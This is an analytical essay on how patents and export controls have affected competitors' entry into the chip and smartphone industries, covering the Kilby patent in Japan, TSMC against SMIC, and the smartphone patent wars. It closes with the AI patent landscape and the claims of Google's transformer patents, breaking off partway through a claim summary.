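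This supports Shapiro's emphasis on many owners. It also shows that chipmakers coped by building anyway and acquiring patents of their own to use if they were sued. The strategy did not always work. In 1998 a much smaller company, S3, sued Intel over its new Merced processor, using patents it had bought from a failed start-up. Intel had already fitted out its factories for the chip, so redesigning it would have been very difficult. Within months Intel settled on terms that observers considered highly favorable to S3, though it stayed in the market.

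### The Kilby patent in Japan

Texas Instruments wanted its own factory in Japan in the 1960s, but the Japanese government generally made foreign companies share ownership with a local partner. The company refused to license its integrated circuit patents to Japanese manufacturers until it was allowed in, which threatened their exports to the United States. Under a deal reached in 1968, Texas Instruments entered through a joint venture with Sony and agreed to license its patents to Japan's chipmakers. It bought out Sony's half a few years later.

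The patents had provided a valuable bargaining position. According to the National Academies' *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992), Japan lifted most of its limits on wholly owned foreign subsidiaries only around 1980. Motorola, which had no such position, was still choosing a Japanese partner at about that time, although by then it mainly wanted to look less like an outsider.

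The patents did not hold the Japanese companies back. Licenses let them build chips without fear of a lawsuit, and by 1986 they were together selling more than their American competitors. That year Texas Instruments sued eight of them and Samsung of South Korea for continuing to make its patented products after their licenses had run out. Sharp, Fujitsu and Toshiba settled within about a year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Texas Instruments Settles Suit With Japanese Company* (1987). Toshiba agreed to pay fees and cross-license its own patents. Samsung became the world's largest maker of memory chips in the early 1990s.

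Texas Instruments applied for the Japanese version of Kilby's patent in 1960 but did not receive it until October 30, 1989, according to *Texas Instruments Receives Chip Patent in Japan* in *Physics Today*. The American patent had already expired. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan Grants Chip Patent to Texas Instruments* (1989) that the Japanese patent would last until November 2001 under the rules of the time, and that analysts expected it to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Tech Monitor reported that Toshiba, Oki, Matsushita and NEC paid royalties on it.

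Fujitsu refused. It went to court in 1991 and won in the Tokyo District Court, then again in Japan's Supreme Court in April 2000. Texas Instruments described the final ruling as a finding that Fujitsu's chips did not infringe. Japanese patent lawyers know the judgment for its holding that suing on a clearly invalid patent was an abuse of the owner's rights. The patent came from a 1971 application that Texas Instruments had split off from an earlier one. Quimbee's *Saiko Saibansho Daisan Sho Hotei* explains that the patent office had refused the earlier application as obvious. Texas Instruments kept its other Japanese license income.

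One of the most fundamental patents in electronics took 29 years to issue in Japan and came into force after the country had built its semiconductor industry. It earned Texas Instruments a great deal of money, but none of the companies it was aimed at stopped making chips because of it.

### TSMC against SMIC

The dispute between TSMC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), now China's largest contract chipmaker, is a closer parallel to the worries about AI because it involved a Chinese latecomer, a foreign leader and accusations of copying. SMIC started in Shanghai in 2000 and hired many people from TSMC. TSMC sued it for patent infringement and trade secret theft, first in the United States in late 2003 and later in Taiwan. A Taiwanese court barred SMIC from recruiting certain kinds of TSMC staff.

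The companies settled in January 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and the two companies cross-licensed their patents until the end of 2010 (TSMC, 2005). TSMC also promised not to sue over a list of specific acts of alleged copying, but it gave SMIC no license to use its trade secrets. The settlement ended the patent dispute, but the companies kept fighting over the trade secrets.

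TSMC sued again in California in August 2006. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, it alleged that SMIC had copied its documents "typographical error for typographical error" and used the secrets in its 0.13-micron and more advanced processes. A jury found against SMIC on November 4, 2009, and the companies settled five days later. TSMC (2009) put the new payments at $200 million, on top of the $135 million SMIC had already paid, and both companies gave up the cross-license. SMIC also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares and the right to buy enough more to reach roughly 10%. SMIC's founder and chief executive, Richard Chang, resigned.

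TSMC announced that the settlement had fully protected its secrets. SMIC (2009) told its customers that it could keep using the disputed technology if it kept the details confidential, and that it expected no interruption to its service. Both statements can be true, because SMIC could not pass the secrets on but kept its production lines running. The $335 million in cash was about a third of SMIC's annual sales at the time, a heavy penalty for a company that was losing money.

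Comparing when SMIC and TSMC began mass-producing each generation of chips shows how far SMIC is behind. The industry names generations in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same space. The dates below are approximate, and SMIC's two most recent generations are only loosely equivalent to TSMC's.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 |
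| 65 nm | 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm class | 2018 | 2021 | 3 |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |

The gap between SMIC and TSMC grew by about a year during the second lawsuit and by another year after the companies settled, so the lawsuit doesn't explain either increase especially well. Each generation of chips costs more and is harder to manufacture than the one before, and SMIC had less money and experience than TSMC. The payments probably hurt SMIC, but they account for at most a year of the gap.

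### Export controls as a comparison

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have tried to hold back Chinese chipmaking by government order. That year Washington cut off Huawei, a Chinese phone and chip company, from American technology, and the Dutch government stopped ASML, the only manufacturer of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from sending one to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The controls widened to the whole Chinese chip industry in October 2022 and have generally tightened since.

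A patent owner usually wants money, so a determined imitator can settle by paying, as SMIC did, whereas a government that imposes export controls wants to keep the technology from the other side. American patents could hurt SMIC in the 2000s because much of its business came from American customers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that China now provides 90.8% of its revenue and the United States 7.8%, so an American injunction would threaten less than a tenth of its sales. Export controls also apply to equipment and know-how abroad, including at foreign factories that use American technology.

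Anyone can read ASML's patents on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, yet no other company sells these machines. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines with 193-nanometer light and print the finest patterns in several passes. The extra steps cause more misalignment and defects, and leave fewer working chips (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

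SMIC has still made progress. Its best chip of late 2025, the Kirin 9030 Pro, went into Huawei's top phone and performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old Android flagship. Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, says Chinese processors perform at the level of 7- and 5-nanometer chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). As a founder he has reason to be optimistic, but the phone comparison suggests he is roughly right.

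The larger shortage is in quantity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe many Chinese AI chip designers competing for the limited number of advanced chips that SMIC can make, and consider this a more immediate constraint than the companies' design ability. A license fee would not create this shortage, because a company that paid it could make as many chips as it could afford.

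Until recently, some of those designers could also send designs to TSMC, which checked each chip against the American limits and made those that passed, some on its 7-nanometer process. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 presumes that these customers' advanced chips fall under the controls. TSMC has told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer has an American license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without the fast memory that AI chips need.

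The same rule covers rented computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license for its chips if it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards. Renting helps explain how Chinese AI models can trail American ones by months while Chinese chips trail by years. The BIS (2026) announcement makes clear that the purpose was to close this route.

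The controls leak, and they also give China an incentive to replace what they block. Chinese companies have reportedly begun mass-producing their own deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly ten times the total cash it paid TSMC, partly because Chinese customers want a domestic supplier. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report that concludes the restrictions helped Chinese firms fix weak points in their supply chains. That may be true of some parts and materials, but China still lacked an EUV machine of its own seven years after the Dutch government blocked the sale.

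How much longer the delay lasts may depend on a pending American bill, the MATCH Act. It would ban sales of the better deep ultraviolet machines to China, and the Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing those already there. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous chip-printing specialist @lithos_graphein, cites an estimate of 350 machines in operation. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Netherlands has an interest in defending its largest company, but its resistance also shows a weakness of export controls, which need the cooperation of every country that makes an essential machine,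 whereas a patent owner can sue alone.

### What was delayed, for whom and for how long

Among established chipmakers with money, patents mostly determined who paid whom. The companies accused in the Kilby patent and SMIC disputes kept producing throughout, and it is hard to find a case where patents caused a delay of more than about a year. Japan's manufacturers overtook America's while paying royalties to American patent holders.

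Small firms had more to lose from patents. Before 1956, Bell's patents had presumably discouraged the young companies that later built on its inventions, although the 17% rise in follow-on patents cannot be converted into years of delay. From the mid-1980s, a new manufacturer without patents to trade faced a large licensing bill on top of the cost of its factory. Design firms could avoid most of that bill, and stronger patents probably made entry easier for them.

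Export controls have delayed Chinese firms more than any patent did, but comparing when SMIC and TSMC reached each chip generation overstates the effect in one way and understates it in another. SMIC was already four years behind TSMC at 28 nanometers, before the strictest controls, so the controls cannot explain the whole five-year gap at 5 nanometers. But by the time SMIC reached 5 nanometers, TSMC had started making 2-nanometer chips, and SMIC could produce its best chips only in limited numbers. The controls may have delayed SMIC's first 5-nanometer-class chip by only a year or two while keeping large-scale production out of reach for much longer.

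## Smartphones: what the patent wars did to entry

Patents cost chipmakers money but rarely kept established ones off the market for long. Smartphones are a harder test because so many companies tried to enter at once. Apple launched its first phone in 2007, and a year later Google released Android, an operating system that any manufacturer could install for free. The newcomers had patents on software and design but few on radio technology, which Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson had been patenting for decades. From 2009 the companies sued each other around the world. Onoz and Giachetti (2023), in *Will Rivals Enter or Wait Outside when Faced with Litigation Risk*, counted 580 patent cases involving 84 phone vendors between 2003 and 2015, most of them in the United States.

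### The lawsuits

Nokia sued Apple in October 2009, and Apple eventually agreed to pay a lump sum and continuing royalties. By then Apple had started suing makers of Android phones, first HTC, the Taiwanese company that made the first one, and then Samsung. The law firm Akin Gump described a common view that the real contest was between operating systems and was being fought through the phone makers.

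| Dispute | Began | Ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia against Apple | October 2009 | June 2011 (20 months) | Apple paid a lump sum and royalties |
| Apple against HTC | March 2010 | November 2012 (32 months) | Ten-year license on secret terms |
| Apple against Samsung, main US case | April 2011 | June 2018 (86 months) | Settlement on secret terms after a $539 million verdict |
| Samsung against Apple, import ban | June 2011 | August 2013 (25 months) | US government vetoed the ban |
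| Apple against Samsung, import ban | July 2011 | October 2013 (27 months) | Ban took effect on some older models |

Courts revised the damages in Apple's main case against Samsung several times. In August 2012 a California jury awarded Apple $1.05 billion. The judge found errors in the jury's arithmetic and ordered a partial retrial, which left the total at about $930 million. An appeals court then struck out $382 million, and Samsung paid Apple $548 million in December 2015. A year later the Supreme Court ruled that a company that copies a phone's design doesn't necessarily owe its profit on the whole phone, which reopened $399 million of the award. A new jury set the total at $539 million in May 2018, and the companies settled a month later.

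That sum equals about nine days of profit for Samsung's mobile division in 2013. Samsung became the world's largest smartphone maker in 2011 and kept that position throughout the case. The judge also refused Apple's request to ban 26 Samsung products, most of which Samsung had already stopped selling. In August 2014 the two companies dropped all their suits outside the United States.

Apple won some temporary bans. A German court stopped sales of Samsung's Galaxy Tab 10.1 tablet in 2011, and Samsung released a modified version. An American court blocked the same tablet for about three months in 2012, lifting the ban after a jury found that the tablet did not infringe Apple's design patent. On the day Apple won its billion-dollar verdict, a South Korean court found that the companies had infringed each other's patents and banned older models from both.

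Most smartphone patent claims failed. Business Insider's *The Totally Useless Patent Wars* charted a count by Florian Mueller of the FOSS Patents blog, in which only 20 of 222 claims established liability and only ten of those produced a lasting injunction. Managing IP's *The lessons from Apple and Samsung's smartphone stalemate* similarly reports that Apple had forced others to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their defense, but the only feature it seemed to own exclusively was "rubberbanding", the way a page bounces when a user scrolls past its end.

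These counts show that the courts rarely removed a large company's phone from sale. They are weaker evidence about small companies, which may have avoided a country or paid for a license before anyone sued.

*Smart Phone Litigation and Standard Essential Patents*, a Hoover Institution paper, found that most smartphone suits involved patents on features or design, rather than patents essential to a technical standard such as 4G. Phones can't connect to the network without using standard-essential patents, whose owners usually promise to license them on fair terms. Features are often easy to replace, so the feature and design suits carried less risk of hold-up. The paper also suggests that large new entrants set off the wave of lawsuits by disrupting the industry. If so, some of the litigation was a consequence of entry.

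### Buying patents by the thousand

Android's supporters needed patents they could use to countersue. When the bankrupt Canadian telecoms company Nortel auctioned about 6,000 patents and applications in June 2011, Google opened the bidding at $900 million. A group that included Apple, Microsoft, Ericsson, Sony and BlackBerry's maker won with a bid of $4.5 billion, or about $750,000 each.

Six weeks later Google agreed to buy the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion. The deal closed in May 2012 and gave Google about 17,000 patents. Google valued the patents and related technology at $5.5 billion in its accounts. It sold the phone business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2014 for $2.9 billion and kept most of the patents.

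Those prices look high in hindsight. The Nortel group's members took the patents they wanted most, then sold the remaining 4,000 or so in December 2014 for $900 million, about $225,000 each. But a company that wanted to enter the American market in 2011 had to plan around that year's prices, and few newcomers could spend billions on patents for protection.

### Import bans

A patent owner can also ask the US International Trade Commission (ITC) to ban imports of infringing goods. The ITC cannot award damages, so this ban, called an exclusion order, is its main remedy. It usually decides faster than a court, often within a year and a half. Factories in Asia make almost all phones sold in the United States, so a ban can remove a model from the market. Niemeyer and Brittingham (2016), in *Smartphone Wars*, call the ITC a popular if niche place to fight over intellectual property. The ITC became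 more attractive to patent owners after 2006, when ordinary courts stopped granting injunctions automatically.

In December 2011 the ITC found that HTC infringed one Apple patent, on software that turns phone numbers and addresses in a message into links. It banned imports of the infringing phones but delayed the ban until April 2012 so that phone networks could adjust, and let HTC import refurbished replacements until the end of 2013. HTC changed the software, but customs officers held two of its new models for about two weeks in May 2012 while they checked that the change had worked. The direct loss was therefore small. HTC's market share was already shrinking, and it kept shrinking after Apple granted it a license.

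In June 2013, Samsung won an import ban on several older iPhones and iPads from the US International Trade Commission (ITC). The president has 60 days to veto an ITC ban, but that power had been delegated to the US trade representative, Michael Froman. He vetoed the ban on August 3, the first such veto since 1987. Samsung's patent was essential to a mobile standard, and Froman was concerned that the owners of such patents could use import bans to extract excessive fees. Samsung could still seek damages in court.

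Six days after the veto, the ITC ordered a ban on some older Samsung phones for infringing Apple's patents, which were not essential to any standard. Froman let it stand in October. Samsung had already designed alternatives that the ITC accepted, so the order had little effect on its sales.

The ITC has power only over physical goods. In 2015, in a dispute over digital models of patients' teeth, an appeals court ruled that the agency could not ban electronic transmissions. The ITC can therefore have phones stopped at customs, but not AI models sent over the internet.

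### Vendors outside the lawsuits

Large companies could afford to fight, redesign their products and settle. In *The Impact of Patent Wars on Firm Strategy*, Paik and Zhu (2016) studied how smartphone vendors not involved in any of the lawsuits reacted. They compared each country's share of a vendor's sales with the intensity of patent litigation worldwide.

As the patent wars intensified, these vendors shifted more of their business to countries with weaker patent protection. The shift was larger among vendors with few patents and among those whose home countries had weak patent systems. For example, a Chinese manufacturer with few patents to countersue with could still grow by selling more phones at home and in Indonesia and fewer in Germany.

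Paik and Zhu's result concerns how vendors divided their sales, which can change without any vendor entering or leaving a country. Onoz and Giachetti studied entry directly, recording when each of 84 vendors began selling phones in each of 45 countries from 2003 to 2015. They measured litigation by the yearly number of press articles about phone patent cases in each country, reasoning that vendors respond to the cases they hear about.

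A vendor that had not yet entered a country had about a 1.3% chance of doing so in any given year. The study estimated how that chance varied with the previous year's litigation, after adjusting for factors such as market size, the strength of patent law, the quality of government and the number of vendors leaving.

In the full model, a one-standard-deviation increase in litigation, or about 30 more articles in a year, was associated with a 46% lower chance of entry for a vendor with an average patent stock and an average history of lawsuits. (The published coefficient is −0.617, and e to the power of −0.617 is about 0.54.) Simpler versions, which assume that litigation deters every vendor equally, put the drop at 24% to 27%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Measuring litigation by active lawsuits instead of articles gives a 34% drop.

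Excluding the United States raised the estimated drop to 52%, and excluding Apple and Samsung, the two most heavily reported litigants, still left a drop of 36%, so the result doesn't depend on that country or those two companies alone.

However, an extra 30 articles would be a large change in most countries. The average was five per country per year and the highest was 481, so the results are most informative about a few countries with heavy litigation.

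Vendors with more patents were more likely to enter a given country. The average vendor had received about 120 phone-related patents in the previous five years. A vendor with about 250 more than that was 24% more likely to enter, other things being equal. The additional 250 patents also seemed to reduce the deterrent effect of litigation from 46% to about 38%.

The evidence that a large patent stock helped more as litigation escalated is weak. Adding this effect to the model did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.29), and an earlier version of the study, in *Three Essays on Competition in the Global Mobile Phone Industry* (Onoz, 2018), found the opposite. A portfolio probably did make it easier to enter foreign markets in general, but these results can't establish that it helped more in the most litigious ones.

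Past lawsuits made vendors more cautious. For a vendor that had been in about three more cases than average, the same rise in litigation reduced the chance of entry by about 84%. Onoz and Giachetti think companies with experience in court understand the risk better.

The study's main weakness is that it compares different countries as well as the same country over time. A market where established brands dominate and phone networks control the shops may have many lawsuits and few newcomers for reasons unrelated to patents. The controls cover only some of these differences. Patent owners also often sue newcomers when they arrive, which makes litigation and entry rise together and biases the estimate toward a smaller deterrent effect. The study supports a real deterrent effect, but I would not treat 46% as a precise measure of it.

 

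### Xiaomi in India and the United States

Xiaomi, a Chinese company founded in 2010, sold cheap, well-equipped phones and had few patents. It began selling in India in July 2014. That December Ericsson sued it there over wireless patents, and the Delhi High Court ordered it to stop selling its phones.

Eight days later the court let Xiaomi resume selling phones with Qualcomm chips, provided it deposited 100 rupees (about $1.60) per phone while the case continued. Phones with other chips remained off sale for longer. The order did not keep Xiaomi out of a market it badly wanted. Onoz and Giachetti's timeline lists Xiaomi as abandoning its products in India, but by the end of 2017 it was the country's largest smartphone vendor.

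Blue Spike, a Texas company, sued Xiaomi over data-protection patents in 2015, before Xiaomi had sold any phones in the United States. The suit named models that Xiaomi had yet to release. That year Hugo Barra, a Xiaomi vice president, told Bloomberg that the company was building "a war chest of sorts" of patents, and that this was one of many factors that determined when it would enter certain markets. Xiaomi bought about 1,500 patents from Microsoft in 2016 and signed a cross-license with Nokia in 2017. It entered Spain later that year and expanded across Western Europe. In mid-2021 it briefly passed Apple to become the world's second-largest smartphone vendor.

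Xiaomi still did not sell its phones in the United States ten years after the Blue Spike suit, even though it had long held a large patent portfolio, so other obstacles must have mattered too. American carriers sell most of the country's phones and choose which brands to offer, and US officials have discouraged them from working with Chinese manufacturers. Patents may have delayed Xiaomi's arrival in Europe by a year or two, but they can't explain its continued absence from the United States.

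Other Chinese vendors made similar decisions. In 2011, Meizu dropped its plans to expand into countries with strong patent protection, and its marketing director said that, as a small player, it didn't want the trouble. Lenovo concentrated on countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines until 2014, when it bought more than 3,800 families of related patents from NEC, as well as Motorola's phone business, which gave it an established American brand.

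### What patent owners asked for and what they received

Patent royalties can also deter entry. *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett, 2014) added up the publicly known royalties on a smartphone's parts and functions, and estimated that they could exceed $120 on a hypothetical $400 phone. iTnews' *High smartphone patent royalties undermine industry profitability* noted that this was close to the $120 to $150 cost of the phone's components, and that the estimate mixed royalty demands with actual payments.

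Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2018), in *An Estimate of the Average Cumulative Royalty Yield*, identified 39 potential licensors of phone patents. In 2016, 29 of them collected royalties, totaling $14.2 billion, while manufacturers sold $425.1 billion worth of phones.

| Estimate | Royalties per phone | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, $400 smartphone | Over $120 | About 30% |
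| Galetovic and colleagues, all phones, 2016 | $7.20 | 3.3% |
| Galetovic and colleagues, if only smartphones paid | $9.60 | 3.4% |
| Galetovic and colleagues, highest case | About $16 | 5.6% |

The highest estimate assumes that manufacturers paid no royalties on 30% of smartphones, so the whole cost fell on the rest, and that patent owners missing from the count collected another $2 billion.

Vendors can't have paid an average of $120 per smartphone. Manufacturers sold about 1.5 billion smartphones a year, so royalties would have come to $180 billion, and no group of patent owners reported income anywhere near that. The lower estimate is a much more reliable measure of payments because about three quarters of the $14.2 billion comes from companies that disclose their licensing income in financial reports.

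Patent owners demand more than they are paid, partly because an announced rate is an opening position in negotiations. James Selna, the judge in a dispute between Ericsson and the phone maker TCL, observed in 2017 that companies had an incentive to announce high rates because the announced figure becomes the most they can later charge. Some owners also never collect royalties. Nortel announced a 1% royalty on its 4G patents but apparently never collected it.

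Vendors that cross-license pay each other little or nothing, so adding up announced royalty rates counts fees they have agreed not to charge. Other vendors don't pay, especially in countries where it is hard to sue them.

Courts have cut some royalty demands drastically. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox game console for a license to its wireless and video patents. Microsoft estimated that this would cost more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 a judge set the fee at about $1.8 million a year.

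Both sides of the dispute had backers with a financial interest in it. Armstrong was an Intel vice president, and Mueller and Syrett were lawyers at WilmerHale, according to the firm's *New Research Compiles Public Data Regarding Patent Royalties on Smartphones*. Android Authority described Mueller and Syrett as Apple's lawyers. Apple paid royalties on its phones, and Intel sold chips to companies that did, so both companies would benefit if courts and regulators thought royalties were too high.

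Galetovic and Haber worked in a Hoover Institution program whose major donors included Microsoft, Pfizer and Qualcomm, while Zaretzki ran a patent consulting firm. The gifts came without conditions, but Qualcomm and Microsoft collected about 60% of the royalties in the study and would benefit if people thought royalties were low. The study's estimate is still the better one, since readers can check most of it against company accounts. The funding is a greater concern for the choice of what to measure than for the estimate's accuracy.

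The average royalty across all vendors understates what a newcomer with no patents to trade pays, as Galetovic and colleagues acknowledge. If vendors with half of all sales pay 2% because they trade licenses, the rest must pay 4.6% for the average to reach 3.3%. In 2018 Xiaomi promised never to earn a net margin above 5% on its hardware, so a 4.6% royalty would be about as large as its maximum hardware profit.

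The estimate also omits the cost of buying patents, paying lawyers and redesigning phones. Payments that a vendor withholds during a dispute can appear years later. IAM's *The smartphone royalty stack* (2022) shows Qualcomm's income after spreading Apple's 2019 and Huawei's 2020 settlement payments back over earlier years.

The patent wars did not noticeably raise the average royalty. Among 22 licensors with data since 2009, royalties stayed between 3% and 3.5% of the value of phone sales through 2016. Android was free to install, but many vendors that used it paid Microsoft for patents that Microsoft said Android infringed. Microsoft's income from those patents rose to an estimated $2.5 billion in 2014, then fell to about $0.8 billion by 2016.

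### Who sold phones, and where

Annual smartphone sales rose from roughly 170 million in 2009 to nearly 1.5 billion in 2016, a period that covers most of the heavy litigation. A 2016 article in Landslide, an American Bar Association magazine, argued that this growth showed a healthy market and not a broken patent system. The growth does show that patents didn't stop smartphones from spreading, but sales might have grown faster or prices fallen further without the litigation.

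The leading vendors also changed. The five largest smartphone makers in 2009 were Nokia, BlackBerry's maker, Apple, HTC and Samsung. By 2016 only Apple and Samsung remained in the top five, and the Chinese companies Huawei, Oppo and Vivo had taken the other three places. Nokia and BlackBerry lost their places despite large patent portfolios, mainly because customers preferred the iPhone and Android. Fordham CLIP's *Patents and Smartphones (Large Players)*, which summarizes a study for WIPO, likewise found that competition stayed very fluid while companies accumulated patents for defense.

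Small smartphone companies also seem to have been largely unhindered by litigation, according to a study reviewed by Written Description (2015), a blog about patent research. The reviewer noted that the study had no comparison group of companies without patents. The study would also miss companies that never entered the market because they feared a lawsuit.

For a rough idea of what the entry estimates mean for one country, suppose 50 vendors are absent from its market and each has a 1.3% chance of entering in any year. About six would enter over ten years. If heavy litigation lowered that chance by 24% to 46% throughout, three to five would enter instead. Customers could still buy a smartphone, but they would have fewer brands to choose from, and probably fewer cheap ones.

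Litigation therefore changed where phones were sold and by whom much more than whether people could buy them. Chinese vendors grew first in China, India and Southeast Asia, where they faced fewer lawsuits, and several bought patents before they moved into richer countries. Litigation probably delayed the vendors that entered those countries by a few years at most. Some never reached the United States, although the phone networks and the government had as much to do with that as patents did.

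## Who holds patents on frontier AI, and whether they would stand up

By raw numbers, AI is already more crowded with patents than smartphones are. WIPO counted more than 435,000 new AI patent families in 2025 alone, while IP.com puts the number of active patents covering a smartphone at up to 250,000. A patent family is the set of applications and patents, in one or more countries, that cover the same invention. WIPO counts a family when a patent office publishes it, so many are applications that no examiner has approved.

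Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up only 8.7% of the 2025 total, but its 37,808 patent families were twice as many as the year before. Patents are published after an 18-month delay, so the research that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has only recently shown up in the counts. Families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to more than 14,100 in 2025.

Inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 generative AI patent families from 2024 and 2025, or about three quarters. The number from American inventors rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. Japan's total rose from 398 to 3,835, mostly because of SoftBank, which filed nearly 3,000 applications in 2023. SoftBank, best known for investing in other companies, now owns more generative AI patent families than any developer of frontier models.

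The totals also depend on what counts as an AI patent. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognize AI patents from their text. They ran it over 13 million patents and found 659,504 AI patents granted in the United States between 2010 and 2023, and 651,629 in China. Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025), in *Owning the Intelligence*, used a dataset built from keywords and patent classification codes, and found about 415,000 worldwide over the same years.

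Under the broader definition, one in five patents that either country granted in 2023 counts as an AI patent. The largest category is planning software, which works out steps toward a goal and has existed for decades. Fang and colleagues also tested the US patent office's list of AI patents. About 60% of the patents on it were not about AI, and the list missed more than 60% of actual AI patents.

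### Citations and the ranking of countries

China has the most AI patents, but American patents receive far more citations. In the data that Santarlasci and colleagues used, China had 220,463 AI patents and the United States 80,371. American patents received 47% of all citations and Chinese patents 27%, an average of about 14 citations per American patent and three per Chinese one. About 15% of the American patents had no citations, compared with 37% of the Chinese ones.

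American patents lead in citations partly because Chinese patents are newer on average and have had less time to collect them. US disclosure rules also lengthen American applicants' lists of citations, and American inventors, like Chinese ones, mostly cite patents from their own country. But European inventors cite American AI patents almost three times as often as European ones, and about a third of the citations to American AI patents came from abroad. Chinese AI patents received an unusually large share of their citations, about 91%, from Chinese inventors.

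Chinese patents cited American AI patents about 138,000 times, five times as often as American patents cited Chinese AI patents. The imbalance remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for the number of patents available to cite in each country. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents draw more on American work, and American AI patents draw less on Chinese work. Citations in both directions have risen since about 2005, despite the political tension.

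A citation may show that an inventor learned from an earlier patent, or only that an examiner found it. Even if Chinese inventors learned from American patents, they don't need a license in China unless the owner also patented the invention there.

### Large owners, public owners and small ones

In the United States, the top 1% of patent owners held just over half of all AI patents at the peak in the mid-2010s. IBM and Microsoft rank near the top in every branch of AI, followed by companies such as Google, Amazon, Samsung and Intel. In China, Tencent and Baidu lead most branches, but universities and state-owned companies such as State Grid, the national electricity utility, also rank high.

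Chinese AI patents come from a wider range of owner types than American ones and are spreading out faster, which fits Fang and colleagues' description of Chinese patenting as more spread out. But they are still more concentrated geographically. Places outside the ten original centers produce about half of American AI patents but only about 26% of Chinese ones, up from 13%. Ownership in China has also become more concentrated over time, as it did in the United States.

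Universities and other educational bodies make up less than 3% of the world's AI patent owners but hold 18% of the patents. A university sells no AI product, so a developer that it sued would have little to countersue over. Private Chinese firms cite patents from Chinese universities and state-owned companies slightly more often than they cite each other's, which suggests that at least some of these public patents contain useful work, although some critics dismiss them as paperwork produced to earn subsidies.

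The companies that build the strongest models do not hold the most patents. The table combines data on patent grants from Santarlasci and colleagues with WIPO's count of generative AI patent families.

| Company | AI patents granted, 2010–2023 | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9,138 | 821 |
| Baidu (two companies) | 6,312 | Among the largest holders |
| Google | 3,331 | 1,083 |
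| Microsoft | 2,863 | 865 |
| OpenAI | Not in the top 20 | 35 filings |

Meta and Anthropic are also outside the top 20 for granted patents. IBM ranks third among American companies with 821 generative AI patent families, so Meta and Anthropic must each have fewer. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and has had little time to build a portfolio.

OpenAI's 35 filings concern product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing. WIPO notes that they do not cover the design of its underlying models, and takes this as a sign that the company relies on secrecy and speed. A company with so few patents has little to trade for a cross-license. By contrast, Sheridan (2023), testifying to the US Senate for Google, said the company held more than 62,000 patents in total, over 27,000 of them American. If a phone or chip company sued Google over AI, Google could countersue with any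 of them.

### Google's transformer patents

Google also owns the patents that come closest to covering the foundations of today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) introduced the transformer in June 2017. Google had filed its first patent application about three weeks earlier, on May 23. The order mattered because in Europe an inventor who publishes before filing generally loses the right to a patent.

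The original transformer was designed for tasks such as translation and had two halves. To translate German into English, for example, an encoder read the whole German sentence and turned each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. A decoder then produced the English sentence one word at a time, using the encoder's output and the words it had already produced.

Both halves relied on self-attention, in which a model computes how much each word should influence the representation of another. For every position i, the model computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a list of numbers. It multiplies the query at position i by the key at each position j, which gives a score for how relevant j is to i. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average of the values becomes the new representation of position i.

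Google received its first patent on the transformer, number 10,452,978, on October 22, 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*. Rapacke Law Group's *What Founders Must Know* notes that the patent requires both an encoder and a decoder. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element the claim lists, so a model without an encoder should fall outside it.

Most current language models have no encoder. Wolfe's *Decoder-Only Transformers* explains that they use only the decoder, which reads the user's prompt and the words it has produced so far as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Many people have therefore concluded that Google's patent does not cover these models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong takes this view in *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, using OpenAI's GPT-2 as the example.

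That conclusion holds for the 2019 patent but not for the rest of the family. US law lets an applicant file a continuation, a later application with the same description and the same priority date but new claims. Google's continuation became patent 10,719,764 in July 2020. Claim 1 of that patent, by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*, never mentions an encoder. In outline, it requires:

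- one or more computers running a neural network that turns an input sequence into an output sequence
- a decoder that receives a representation of every item in the input
- at least one layer in the decoder that applies self-attention to the positions before the one it is generating
- queries, keys and values that the layer derives from its own inputs.

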